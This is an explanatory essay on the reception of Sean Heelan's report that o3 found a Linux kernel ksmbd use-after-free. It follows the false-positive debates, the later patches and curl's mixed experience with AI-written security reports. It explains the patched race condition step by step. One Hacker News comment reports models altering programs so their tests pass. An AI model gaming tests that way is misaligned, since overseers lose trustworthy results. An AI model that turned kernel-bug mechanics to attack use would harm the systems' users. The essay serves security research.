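# How Security and AI-Risk Circles Received Sean Heelan's o3 Zero-Day Post

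## What did Heelan's post report and claim?

On 22 May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published a blog post, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, reporting that o3, a commercial language model, had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Security researchers, open-source maintainers and people concerned with AI risk drew different lessons from the post. The main dispute, already present in the early Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, was about the many wrong reports the model produced alongside the right one.

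Heelan holds an Oxford doctorate on automatic exploit generation, which means getting computers to write programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities. The thesis is titled *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*. According to Heelan's *About Me* page, Heelan has worked independently since 2023, most recently on using language models to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them.

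The model was o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) presented it as its most powerful reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. As of late 2026, OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT. Under its deprecation schedule, programmers will lose access on 11 December 2026, and the recommended replacement is gpt-6.1-sol. Heelan's figures therefore describe what a leading model could do in the spring of 2025.

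The vulnerability was in ksmbd, a file server built into the Linux kernel that uses SMB, a protocol for sharing files over a network. Bugs in such a server matter because an attacker can reach it from another machine, and because code inside the kernel runs with full control of the computer. It also matters here that ksmbd processes many client commands at the same time in separate worker threads, as described in the kernel documentation's *KSMBD* page.

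Heelan was looking for one type of bug, the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. The system may have reused that memory in the meantime. If an attacker can influence what is stored there, the program may treat the attacker's data as its own.

### The logoff bug

CVE-2025-37899 (the label is an entry number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) is a use-after-free in the code that handles a client's request to log off. It depends on timing between two connections:

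1. A client connects to the server and logs in. ksmbd creates a session, and the session holds a pointer to a user object, which records who has logged in.
2. The client opens another connection and binds it to the same session, as SMB 3.0 and later versions allow. Both connections now share one user object.
3. On the new connection the client sends an ordinary request, such as a write to a file. A worker thread starts on it and will need to look at the user object along the way.
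4. On the original connection the client logs off. The thread handling the logoff waits for any requests still running on its own connection, but not for those on the other one. It then frees the user object and, a moment later, sets the session's pointer to NULL, the value that means "nothing here".
5. The thread handling the write is still running and reaches for the user object.

If that thread reads the pointer after the user object is freed but before the pointer is reset, it accesses released memory. If it reads the pointer just after the reset, it follows an empty pointer and the kernel can crash. The kernel usually prevents this with a reference count, which tracks how many threads are using an object, and frees the object only when the count reaches zero. ksmbd kept such a count for the session but not for the user object inside it.

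o3's report set all this out in numbered steps, with the relevant code, and concluded that an attacker could use the bug to run code of their choice inside the kernel. The post contains no proof of concept, an input or program that triggers the bug and so shows that it is real. The bug itself is not in doubt, though. Heelan's *ksmbd* patch (2025), which the kernel's developers committed on 25 April, deletes the four lines that freed the user object at logoff. Its description gives a slightly different example from o3's: the other connection is still in the middle of binding to the session when the logoff arrives.

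Heelan called the bug a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds it, so no fix exists yet. That was true when o3 reported the bug, but the fix was four weeks old by the time the public read about it. The catalogue entry, which OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* reproduces, dates from 20 May and now lists Heelan's post and a Hacker News discussion among its references.

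### Two experiments, 100 runs each

Heelan began auditing ksmbd manually as a break from building tools around language models. When o3 came out, Heelan used a bug from that audit as a quick test of the new model, and had not set out to find the zero-day with it.

The test bug, CVE-2025-37778, is also a use-after-free involving the same user object. It occurs when a client logs in through Kerberos, a widely used authentication system. If the session is already valid, ksmbd frees the existing user object and calls a function that should supply a new one. That function can return without doing so, and later code uses the freed object. To find the bug, a reader has to work out how to get the session into the valid state, how to make the function fail to supply a replacement, and where else the code uses the freed object. Heelan considered this neither trivial nor "insanely complicated", and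 said one could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would do as the engine of an automated bug-finding system, so he had to select the code by a rule that a machine could apply. He took the handler for one SMB command, the functions it called directly or indirectly to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests and opens and closes connections. For the handler containing the Kerberos bug, this came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). However, Heelan picked a depth of three because the bug required it, and a system auditing unfamiliar code would have to guess how deep to go.

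o3 also had some help from its instructions. Heelan told it to look for use-after-free bugs in particular and supplied a short explanation of ksmbd, its architecture and the attacks it has to withstand. The system prompt, which Heelan published as *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, cast the model as an expert in Linux kernel vulnerabilities. It asked for the full path through the code from entry point to bug, with an account of how an attacker would satisfy every condition along the way, and it told the model to prefer no report at all to a false one. o3 had no tools: it could read the code, but could not run it or test its own suspicions.

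Heelan then ran the same prompt and code 100 times. A language model's output varies from run to run, so repetition shows how often it finds the bug. o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 runs and reported the code as clean, a false negative, in 66. Heelan counts "the remaining 28 reports" as false positives, reports of bugs that do not exist.

Those figures add up to 102, and Heelan does not explain the surplus. The most likely reason is that his wording switches from runs to reports, since a single run can report more than one bug, but a counting error could produce the same total. Either way, o3 made roughly three and a half false reports for every true one and reported no bug about two-thirds of the time.

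Heelan ran the same test on two models from Anthropic, a rival company. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan read this as a two- to threefold improvement of o3 over Sonnet 3.7 "on this benchmark at least". The qualification is needed because, with counts this small, two equally capable models would show a gap at least as large as o3's 8 to 3 about one time in five. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. Heelan also noted that o3's output resembled a bug report written by a human, though it was sometimes too terse, while Sonnet 3.7's was closer to a work log.

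In the larger experiment, Heelan gave o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once, rather than a careful selection of code. With the connection code included, this came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. If o3 could handle that much, a future tool could simply give it whole files. Heelan again made 100 runs, but performance fell sharply, and o3 found the Kerberos bug in only 1 of them. While reading the other outputs, however, Heelan found a report of a similar bug in the logoff handler. This bug, now listed as CVE-2025-37899, was new to Heelan.

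Heelan's post mentions only "a report" of the new bug, so how often o3 found it is less clear than many retellings suggest. Simon Willison, the programmer whose command-line tool Heelan used for the runs, wrote in a summary with the same title as the post that o3 found the new bug in 1 of the 100 runs, but Heelan gives that figure for the known bug.

Heelan also gives no count of false positives for the larger experiment, only a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1:50, an informal measure of useful output against useless output. Heelan may have based that ratio on two useful reports, one for each bug, among 100 outputs, but this is a guess. If so, the noise includes every run that found no bugs, and reading such a run takes far less time than checking a plausible report of a bug that doesn't exist. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many false reports Heelan had to read.

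Heelan also cautions that the code file used in the smaller experiment was lost before the post went up and had to be regenerated. The published version should be effectively identical, but Heelan did not rerun the experiment to check.

### The fix that fell short

o3's report on the logoff bug had a side effect that Heelan found almost as interesting as the discovery. Heelan had already proposed a repair for the Kerberos bug, and Heelan's first *ksmbd* patch went into the kernel. It added one line, which set the pointer to NULL immediately after freeing the user object, so that later code would no longer find a pointer to released memory.

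The logoff handler already did that, and o3's report explained why it was still vulnerable. A thread serving another connection bound to the same session can use the object in the short gap between the freeing and the resetting. The Kerberos code had the same gap. Heelan had exploited session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd bug but did not think of it when writing this patch.

Heelan's second patch in response to o3's report removed the early freeing altogether. If a session already has a user, the new code compares the person logging in with that user and refuses anyone else. The remaining hole got its own catalogue number, CVE-2025-37924. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail*, repeats Heelan's explanation of why resetting the pointer was not enough.

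Heelan then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug from the smaller experiment. Some contained the same mistake as Heelan's patch, but others included a warning that session binding would defeat the patch. Heelan wrote that using o3 from the start would "in theory" have led to a better first repair. The hedge was there because o3 produced so many false positives that it was far from certain anyone would have read each report closely enough to notice the warning.

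### What Heelan concluded

Heelan's main claim was that o3 was now likely enough to produce a correct result to be worth an expert's time and effort in vulnerability research. Earlier models had shown hints of promise, Heelan wrote, but had not lived up to them on real problems. Heelan argued that even if progress stopped at o3, everyone in the field should work out which parts of their job it could help with and build the tools to connect it. Heelan also believed, with the caveat "as far as I'm aware", that the post was the first public account of a language model finding this kind of bug, which requires following how concurrent connections share an object.

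The practical claim rests on one expert's experience with one piece of software, which that expert had just been auditing by hand. Heelan does not record how long it took to read the outputs, and whether o3 is worth an expert's time depends heavily on that. Heelan also goes beyond the data in writing that there is "a reasonable chance" o3 can solve, or help to solve, a problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In the experiments, o3's success rate on a single bug was 8 per cent with 3,300 lines of code and 1 per cent with 12,000. However, the zero-day came from the 12,000-line runs, which were above Heelan's suggested limit.

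Heelan also acknowledged that o3 would still often produce nonsense and frustrate its user. Heelan had not tested the system prompt and had no idea whether its pleas against false positives helped or hurt, and described writing it as closer to "saying a prayer" than to engineering. When a reader objected in the comments that language models do not reason or comprehend anything, Heelan replied that "solve" would serve just as well as "comprehend", and that the same claim would apply to a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes) if it had solved a similar problem.

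Heelan told expert vulnerability researchers that "the machines aren't about to replace you" and would instead make them more productive. That forecast was about o3 at the time. In January 2026, after experiments with newer models, Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that an attacking group's computing budget, rather than the number of hackers it employed, would soon limit what it could do.

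## Did the false positives undercut the result?

Commenters disagreed mainly over whether a tool that is wrong so often had saved Heelan any work. Heelan's own submission of the post to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, drew only a handful of replies, but another user's submission, *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, started a much longer argument. On Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, Karna's *ChatGPT's o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code* drew 49 comments, many of them scornful.

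On Lemmy, drspod wrote that if Heelan had spent as much time auditing the code as evaluating "100s of incorrect LLM reports", Heelan would "no doubt" have found the second bug unaided. Nobody can check this, because Heelan did not record the hours. But "100s" is probably too high, since o3 made 28 false reports in the smaller experiment and the larger one had only 100 runs. drspod's certainty is also hard to justify, because Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand, had already used session binding to reach an earlier bug, and still wrote a patch with the same gap as the logoff code.

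In another Lemmy thread, drspod compared o3 to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. But chance is a poor explanation here. A report on 12,000 lines of code can be wrong in many places, and o3's report correctly identified the object, the two connections and the order of events. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the Kerberos bug in the same number of tries.

### How much reading for one bug

Defenders of the result thought the ratio was good for this kind of search. On Hacker News, andix called 1:50 "a great detection ratio for finding a needle in a haystack". FauxLiving wrote on Lemmy that nobody has to read the runs in which o3 reported nothing. In the smaller experiment, that leaves 36 reports, 8 of them (22 per cent) correct. Someone reading them in random order would find the first correct one at about the fourth report, on average (37 divided by 9). If the surplus in Heelan's figures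 is a counting error and there were really 26 false reports, the share rises to 24 per cent and the first correct report still comes at about the fourth, on average.

FauxLiving then overstated the result, describing 2 in 9 of the reports as real zero-days and imagining 40 reports in which 10 contained a new bug. All eight correct reports described the same bug, which Heelan already knew about. Someone who read all 36 actual reports would have one vulnerability and 28 false leads.

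A user of such a tool might not need 100 runs. If each run has a probability *p* of finding the bug, and the runs are independent, then *n* runs will find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how many runs it takes to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the Kerberos bug at each of its two success rates, and roughly what the input would cost.

| | One command handler | All command handlers |
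|---|---|---|
| Input per run | 27,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Runs that found the Kerberos bug | 8 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Runs for a 90 per cent chance of finding it | 28 | 230 |
| Input cost in May 2025 | about $8 | about $230 |
| Input cost from 10 June 2025 | about $1.50 | about $46 |

The costs are based on the prices that Willison (2025) recorded: $10 per million input tokens at first, then $2 after OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent. Output cost four times as much per token, but Heelan does not give its length. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per run, output would have added about $92 to the $230. This supports JFingleton's remark on Hacker News that the cost of the model is tiny compared with the price of a zero-day. In the same thread, Balooga asked whether the $3,000 to $30,000 reportedly spent on solving a single puzzle from the ARC-AGI reasoning test was a better comparison.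 The token prices suggest it was not, and the expensive part is the expert who reads the reports.

The 1 per cent rate is much less certain than the 8 per cent rate because it is based on a single success. The rate for the logoff bug is unknown. If it was also about 1 per cent, another 100 runs would miss the bug 37 per cent of the time, so Heelan may have been somewhat lucky.

A reader doesn't normally know whether there is a bug to find, and this is the most important thing the arithmetic leaves out. Heelan did know in the smaller experiment, as WalnutLum pointed out to FauxLiving on Lemmy. Suppose an auditor runs o3 100 times on each of ten handlers, only one of which contains a bug, and o3 makes 28 false reports on every handler. The auditor has 288 reports, of which 8 are right, and will read about 32 on average to find a correct one. The assumed number of false reports may be much too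 high or much too low. Heelan reports no runs on a repaired version of the code, which would have shown how often o3 reports a bug when there is none.

Auditors also have trouble knowing when to stop running o3. If 28 runs on one handler turn up no real bug, the auditor has read and rejected about eight false reports, and there is still a 10 per cent chance that the runs missed a bug as easy to find as the Kerberos one. For a bug that o3 finds in 1 run out of 100, that chance is about 75 per cent.

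Some reports also take longer to judge than others. Retr0id noted on Hacker News that Heelan knew the codebase well, which put him in a good position to tell real bugs from false reports, and thought the real gains would come from automating that step. For someone new to ksmbd, each false report could mean hours of learning how sessions and connections work. WalnutLum's other complaint was that Heelan had not counted the false positives in the larger experiment. This is the most damaging gap in the post's evidence, because the zero-day came from that experiment and nobody can say how many wrong reports it took to find it.

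In the small thread under Heelan's own submission, cadamsdotcom suggested having a model read all the runs and write a single summary. A simple version would keep only the findings that many runs share. That might have kept the Kerberos bug in the smaller experiment, where eight reports agreed on it. In the larger experiment, it would have discarded that bug, which only one run found, and quite possibly the zero-day too.

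Heelan's results contradict one criticism of the model. On Hacker News, threeseed claimed that every language model ignores its instructions when they conflict with its overriding goal of giving an answer, true or not. Heelan had asked o3 to prefer no report to a false one, and in 66 of 100 runs it reported no bug. The instruction may have had no effect, but o3 was clearly able to report no bug, even though that was wrong here because the code contained one.

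### Did Heelan lead o3 to the bug?

Several commenters thought the test was too easy because Heelan had chosen the code and named the type of bug. They were right about the smaller experiment. Heelan already knew the bug when he set the rule for selecting the code, so the 8 per cent success rate reflects favourable conditions.

The objection has less force against the zero-day. In the larger experiment Heelan gave o3 every command handler and, not knowing about the new bug, could not have steered o3 towards it. A reader called Ryan, commenting on Heelan's post, pointed out that the new bug was closely related to the Kerberos bug used as the test, and so not a surprising find. The prompt did not describe the Kerberos bug, so o3 was not copying a pattern it had been shown. But o3 still had some help, because Heelan asked for use-after-free bugs in code that contained at least two, and the result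 is little evidence of how o3 would do on other types.

ksmbd was also promising ground. The security company Doyensec reported 23 bugs in it during a separate research project, which *ksmbd - Fuzzing Improvements and Vulnerability Discovery* (2025) describes. One Hacker News commenter asked why Heelan had not picked something older and more heavily used. In code that many people have already searched, there would be fewer real bugs to set against the false reports, and the ratio would probably be worse.

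Later work suggests that hints matter a great deal, but that a machine can supply some of them. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on two vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised as finds by its Claude Mythos model. Given the whole file, none of the models found the bug, and they needed what Semgrep called "extremely revealing hints". Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it has an interest in the outcome. The number of attempts also matters. A model that finds a bug in 1 run out of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it in all of ten runs.

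*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a way to avoid hand-picking the code to search. A script ran Anthropic's coding agent on every source file in the Linux kernel, each time with a hint that the bug was probably in that file. The hint may well have been false for most files, but the person running the script did not need to know where to look. The method found a bug in the kernel's NFS file-sharing code that takes two cooperating clients to exploit. By itself, it does nothing to reduce false positives, and searching every file creates many more chances to produce them.

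### Making the kernel crash

Many defenders agreed that reading reports by hand would not scale, and proposed having the model prove its own claims. On Hacker News, manmal suggested having it write tests for each lead, but noted that this was still expensive. threeseed replied that, in their experience, half the time the model would change the program to make the tests pass.

moyix's answer was to forbid that. The model has to produce an input that triggers the bug in the unmodified program, as an attacker would. Success is checked with KASAN, a memory-error detector that developers can build into a test version of the kernel. KASAN tracks which memory is in use and prints an error when code touches memory that the kernel has already freed. The model can keep sending inputs to ksmbd until KASAN reports an error. Heelan took a similar view in the comments on the post, saying that with a way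 to verify the results, it doesn't matter if 99 per cent of them are nonsense.

Other Hacker News commenters doubted that such a mechanism would be easy to build. One argued that making complex software testable is orders of magnitude harder than writing its main logic, and that nobody can quickly retrofit an old codebase for security testing. Another warned that a developer may be unable to tell whether the bug is absent or the attempt to reproduce it is faulty.

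ksmbd avoids part of this problem because it has a well-defined way in: a tester can send it network messages without restructuring the code. Even so, Doyensec's experience shows how much work that can take. Its researchers rewrote Microsoft's protocol specification by hand as a grammar for generating valid requests. They changed ksmbd's login code so that their tests could get past it, removed a limit on simultaneous operations, and gave up on Kerberos as impractical. They also sorted through the resulting crashes manually. So they did not leave the program unmodified, and their setup could not have reached Heelan's Kerberos bug. A model that can write code might do some of this work itself, but o3 had no tools in Heelan's experiments.

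A crash test can also reject real bugs, because a proof of concept can fail when the timing is difficult, as it is with the logoff bug. A tester can add a delay to the kernel to make the timing easier, but is then no longer testing the unmodified program. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, argues that if a proof of concept is required, a false report wastes only energy and does no harm to security, because its proof of concept won't work. Requiring a working proof of concept would have spared Heelan most of the false reports, but it might also have discarded the zero-day.

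By 2026, researchers had built the proposal into working systems. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes one in which a model assesses each suspected vulnerability from the position of a realistic attacker. The system then generates an exploit environment and runs it in a disposable container. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the publishing system WordPress, with substantially fewer false positives. These are ordinary programs, which are easier to isolate and restart than a kernel.

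Asking a second model to check the first seems to help less. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, summarised another team's experience with a bug-hunting bot whose raw findings were about 80 per cent false, close to o3's 78 per cent in the smaller experiment. A second agent, set up to disprove the findings, cut this to about 60 per cent. If it rejected no real bugs, it removed about 50 of every 80 false findings.

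### The missing proof of concept

One Hacker News commenter objected strongly that Heelan had not supplied a proof of concept. The commenter argued that something outside the code o3 saw might have made the bug impossible to trigger, and that an influential post should not set the example of publishing an unvalidated report. The commenter wanted the old hacker rule "PoC || GTFO" (prove it or go away) applied more strictly than ever to reports from models. The commenter was also surprised that the kernel's developers had accepted a fix without a proof of concept, but suspected that large projects will often merge a patch when the code could clearly be better.

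Heelan replied that the bug was real but probably hard to exploit in practice. Heelan said that the timing was "quite precise and tight", that ksmbd had better bugs for an attacker, and that he had not tried to exploit this one. He called ranking bugs by how easy they are to exploit a "luxury problem" that people could worry about once models could find bugs reliably at all.

That is a reasonable defence of the main claim, which was about finding bugs, and this bug was real. But the commenter had a point about severity, since neither o3 nor Heelan had shown that an attacker could use the bug to run code in the kernel. Josh Aas, co-founder of the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites, wrote in *vulns and llms* (2026) that AI-generated vulnerability reports now usually contained a real bug but still commonly misjudged its severity or exploitability.

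Later work also supported Heelan's remark about better bugs. Doyensec's *ksmbd - Exploiting CVE-2025-37947* (2025) describes a working exploit for a different ksmbd flaw that lets a logged-in user write outside the intended area of memory. The exploit needs a writable shared folder and an optional setting. The researchers ran short of time and settled for an attack that requires existing access to the machine.

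### Inefficient fuzzing, or reasoning?

David Gerard, who writes the AI-sceptical blog *Pivot to AI*, was unimpressed by the 100 runs. Hacker News user sebstefan had sent him the post, thinking it came close to the kind of evidence Gerard had asked for, such as valuable code contributions or non-trivial bugs found in mature open-source projects. According to sebstefan, Gerard answered, "That's just fuzzing but vastly less efficient?" Gerard added that the question had never been whether someone had used AI for anything at all in open source.

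Heelan had made much the same comparison without meaning it as an insult. He wrote in the comments that it was more useful to think of language models as like fuzzing, "where you are sampling from a distribution", than to believe that they comprehend anything. The post places them much closer to a human code auditor than to a fuzzer in creativity, flexibility and generality. The two views are compatible, since one is about how to use the model and the other about what it can produce. But o3 differs from a fuzzer in a way that matters for the false positives. A fuzzer runs the inputs it produces, so a crash is already evidence of a fault, whereas o3 produced arguments about code that a person had to check one by one.

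Gerard's side of the comparison looks strong on the number of bugs. Doyensec fuzzed ksmbd with syzkaller, a tool for testing kernels, on 20 virtual machines at 20 to 30 program executions per second. It reported 23 bugs from the project, while o3 found two in Heelan's experiments. But Doyensec's work took weeks of machine time and the manual preparation, and neither of Heelan's bugs is on its list. The fuzzer could not reach the Kerberos bug. The logoff bug needs two connections that share a session, and the fuzzer may never have hit the right combination, or Doyensec may have found the bug after Heelan had already reported it. Fuzzing can also be noisy, and Doyensec got many false positives when it tried KCSAN, which looks for threads that use the same memory without coordinating.

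Gerard's claim of "vastly less efficient" is unproven, and it may be wrong for these two bugs. Gerard's other point, that the model did not contribute to an open-source project by itself, is stronger, because Heelan chose the target, recognised the correct report and wrote the patch.

Ryan objected to the words "reason" and "comprehend", and Heelan offered "solve" instead. Ryan argued that language models only predict sequences of characters, and that it would be reckless for security teams to rely on them as if they understood code. A Hacker News commenter made the milder point that it was a stretch to conclude from this experiment alone that o3 was reasoning. Heelan admitted he had put "next to no thought" into the philosophical question.

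The experiments can't settle that question, but they show why Ryan's practical worry was justified. When run repeatedly on the same code, o3 gave different answers about whether there was a bug and how to fix it. A person who had understood the code would not usually change their mind between readings. A single answer from o3 was therefore weak evidence, but Heelan insisted on verification, so nobody had to trust one. Ryan accepted the clarification and agreed that language models would have a place in bug finding, but still thought it irresponsible to hand them all of the analysis.

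## How does the post compare with the AI reports that flooded curl?

Heelan checked o3's output before reporting anything. That same spring, other people were sending unchecked model output to open-source projects as security reports, and curl became the best-known project to complain. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. On 6 May 2025, sixteen days before Heelan's post, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project had still not seen one valid security report made with AI help. As Willison recorded that day, Stenberg also announced that curl would ask every reporter whether they had used AI and would instantly ban anyone who submitted "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless AI-generated text.

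Stenberg could only judge the reports he recognised as AI-made. Bad ones are often easy to spot, but someone who used a model and then checked the result carefully might never mention it. In *Daniel's week* of 9 May 2025, a weekly email to people who follow his work, Stenberg admitted that it was not always easy to tell whether a report was AI-made.

Readers of Heelan's post soon brought up curl. On Hacker News, in *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, firesteelrain hoped that the result was "legit and not what keeps happening to curl". In the Lemmy thread where WalnutLum had criticised the ratio, some_guy argued that since curl's AI submissions had all been worthless, Heelan's result looked like "a lucky one-off". some_guy later explained that Heelan had been lucky in his choice of codebase, and that nobody should expect o3 to succeed 8 times in 100 on every project. That was a fair point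 about a test on one piece of software, but curl's experience was weak evidence for it, because the quality of those reports depended on the people sending them as well as on the models.

Several commenters made this argument. quentinp wrote on Hacker News that many AI users can't tell which reports are real or how serious they are, so open-source projects get spam. GnuLinuxDude said on Lemmy that the successes were "curated by experts, specifically", and that many other people used the same tools and failed without intending to spam. FauxLiving, who had defended Heelan's ratio, also didn't want people to send model-written reports to developers. 8uurg drew the opposite conclusion from some_guy. 8uurg had expected o3 to produce only the kind of spam curl was getting, and was impressed that it found a real bug at all.

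Stenberg had made a similar point in a January 2024 post, which firesteelrain's warning linked to. Willison quotes him as suspecting that even a tiny but intelligent human check would make such tools much more useful, and Heelan's check was much more extensive than that.

Other people compared Heelan's post with the AI reports sent to curl, but Stenberg himself does not seem to have commented on the post. He didn't mention it in his weekly emails of 23 May, 30 May and 6 June 2025, although he discussed AI slop at some length in the second.

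### What a false report costs

By 9 May 2025, curl had received 32 vulnerability reports that year. Two described real vulnerabilities, ten described ordinary bugs and six were AI slop. Stenberg thought some of the other 14 might be slop too.

Stenberg estimated that the team spent several hours on every report, but nobody measured it. At an assumed four hours each, the six slop reports would have taken about 24 hours over four months, which is a small total. He complained mainly that a report took very little effort to submit and a lot to dismiss. The work also fell on a few people, because vulnerability reports start out private to keep attackers from reading them, and only the security team can deal with them. The team can't safely ignore a report either, because it might be true.

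The problem got worse during the year. When Stenberg explained why the project gave up its bug bounty, which paid for valid vulnerability reports, he described a serious mental toll. He also suspected some reporters of bad faith. He said they twisted whatever they found into something terrible and argued at length when the team disagreed, but rarely helped to improve curl.

GnuLinuxDude had blamed two incentives, the bounty and the prestige of having a CVE to put on a CV. The curl project came to agree about the bounty. In a statement that TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reproduces, it concluded that paying for reports had tempted people to invent problems, which overloaded the team. Someone who can generate reports almost for free has reason to send them all for even a small chance of payment, since it is the maintainers who have to deal with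 the wrong ones.

The second incentive is harder to document, but one case shows how far a reporter may go for a CVE. Stenberg describes a bug in how curl compared a website's name with its security certificate. It mattered only if the name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl to explain its decision again in May and in June before siding with the project. Stenberg declined to speculate about the reporter's motives and does not blame AI for this case.

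### Comparing the rates

Stenberg wrote that in earlier years somewhat more than 15 per cent of submissions to curl turned out to be vulnerabilities. From 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Heelan's ratio of 1:50 is lower than either figure, but it describes raw model output, while curl's percentages describe reports that people chose to send. The kernel's developers received only one new vulnerability from that output, together with a patch.

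Heelan's smaller experiment shows how much work filtering could save the kernel's developers. Suppose 100 strangers had each run o3 once on that code and submitted any bug it reported. The developers would have received about 36 reports, 28 of them false and the other eight all describing the same bug. At four hours each, they would have spent 112 hours on the false ones. The share of correct reports, 22 per cent, would still have been higher than curl's in its better years. Developers can therefore waste a lot of time even when the share of correct reports is respectable, especially if many people run the same model on the same code.

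curl's percentages also count only vulnerabilities. A report of an ordinary bug lowers the rate, although the project may be glad to have it. Of the 32 reports in early 2025, 6 per cent described a vulnerability, but 38 per cent described a real fault of some kind. Critics who took curl's figures to mean that nearly everything else was invented were overstating the problem.

### An expert tries AI tools on curl

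In autumn 2025, Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of potential problems in curl that he had found with a set of AI-assisted code scanners. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings". According to Willison, Stenberg had already made 22 fixes and had more than twice that many issues left to go through. On 2 October, Willison counted 49 completed code changes that credited Rogers's data. A slightly different search that he posted in the Hacker News thread *Potential issues in curl found using AI assisted tools* gave 55.

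Most of these were small bugs, and Stenberg thought one or two might be security flaws. By his measure for vulnerability reports, Rogers's list would have scored about 3 per cent at best, no better than the submissions that were wearing the team out. He welcomed it because the faults were real and Rogers had not presented each one as an emergency. Rogers had left in some trivial items, and Stenberg spoke of having to "wade through" them.

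Rogers's experience also supports the people who said that Heelan's skill mattered, because someone still had to know which tool to trust, and when. In his review of the scanners, which Willison reproduces, Rogers praised ZeroPath for its "intimidatingly good" findings but complained that another scanner found real vulnerabilities along with "tons of" false positives.

Over the next few months, curl received both useful AI-assisted reports and slop. In a review of 2025 that appears alongside *My first 20,000 curl commits* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop reports had "really exploded". He also credited reports from ZeroPath and Aisle, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, with several hundred bug fixes. *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 records six new security reports, two of them obvious slop and one a real problem. The real one brought the number of vulnerabilities awaiting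 publication to three, all found by AI-powered tools. By January, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

Stanislav Fort, a co-founder of AISLE, argued in a passage quoted on the company's website that mass adoption had ruined the typical report while making the best ones better. AISLE has an obvious interest in saying so, but curl's records support the description. It also explains how some_guy and Heelan could both be right about what they had seen in May, because some_guy was looking at what the average user sent in and Heelan at what an expert could get out of a model.

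### The slop stops

curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The number of reports dropped sharply. This looks like evidence that money had been the cause, but in *curl security moves again* (2026) Stenberg wondered whether the change of platform had also put people off. GitHub proved unsuitable, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

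The reports later resumed, but their quality had improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, published on 22 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, that almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and that most were very good. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some of the worst reporters, but it can't easily explain why the remaining reports became so much better. Stenberg's informal poll also points to better tools. The copy of the post at app.flus.fr lists more than two dozen other projects whose developers had noticed the same trend, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, and it is unlikely that all of these projects had just cancelled a bounty.

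This also settled a disagreement from the Lemmy thread. WalnutLum thought language models were near the limit of their improvement and would not get much better at analysing code. Luffy argued that a large improvement would need more training data than the world could supply. 8uurg replied that developers could improve the models in other ways, such as by training them on bug reports that people had marked as real or false. Whatever the developers did, less than a year later the maintainer whom the sceptics had cited was receiving good AI-assisted reports almost every day.

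The "good" reports usually did not describe a vulnerability, though. In one week in April 2026, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to *Daniel's week* of 11 April. Most of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

The same was true of a much more famous model. In May, curl received the results of a scan by Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and its results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg reported that his team spent several hours on the five and agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour curl already documents, and the last was a bug with no security impact. The results also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any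 false positives.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". His view had some support in curl's case, since earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months. But he pointed out that those tools had come first, when there were easier bugs to find. One scan of a heavily audited project is also weak evidence of how Mythos would do elsewhere. Stenberg also said that AI-powered analysers in general were now far better at finding security flaws than traditional ones.

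### Too many good reports

By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his working time on them and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his hours. For each real vulnerability, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, find when the bug entered the code, and write a public description. A false report requires only the first step, so a true one can take much longer.

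In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg later called this possibly its best decision in a long while, in a post that appears alongside *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The pause did not reduce the number of undiscovered bugs. The 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as curl published in all of 2025.

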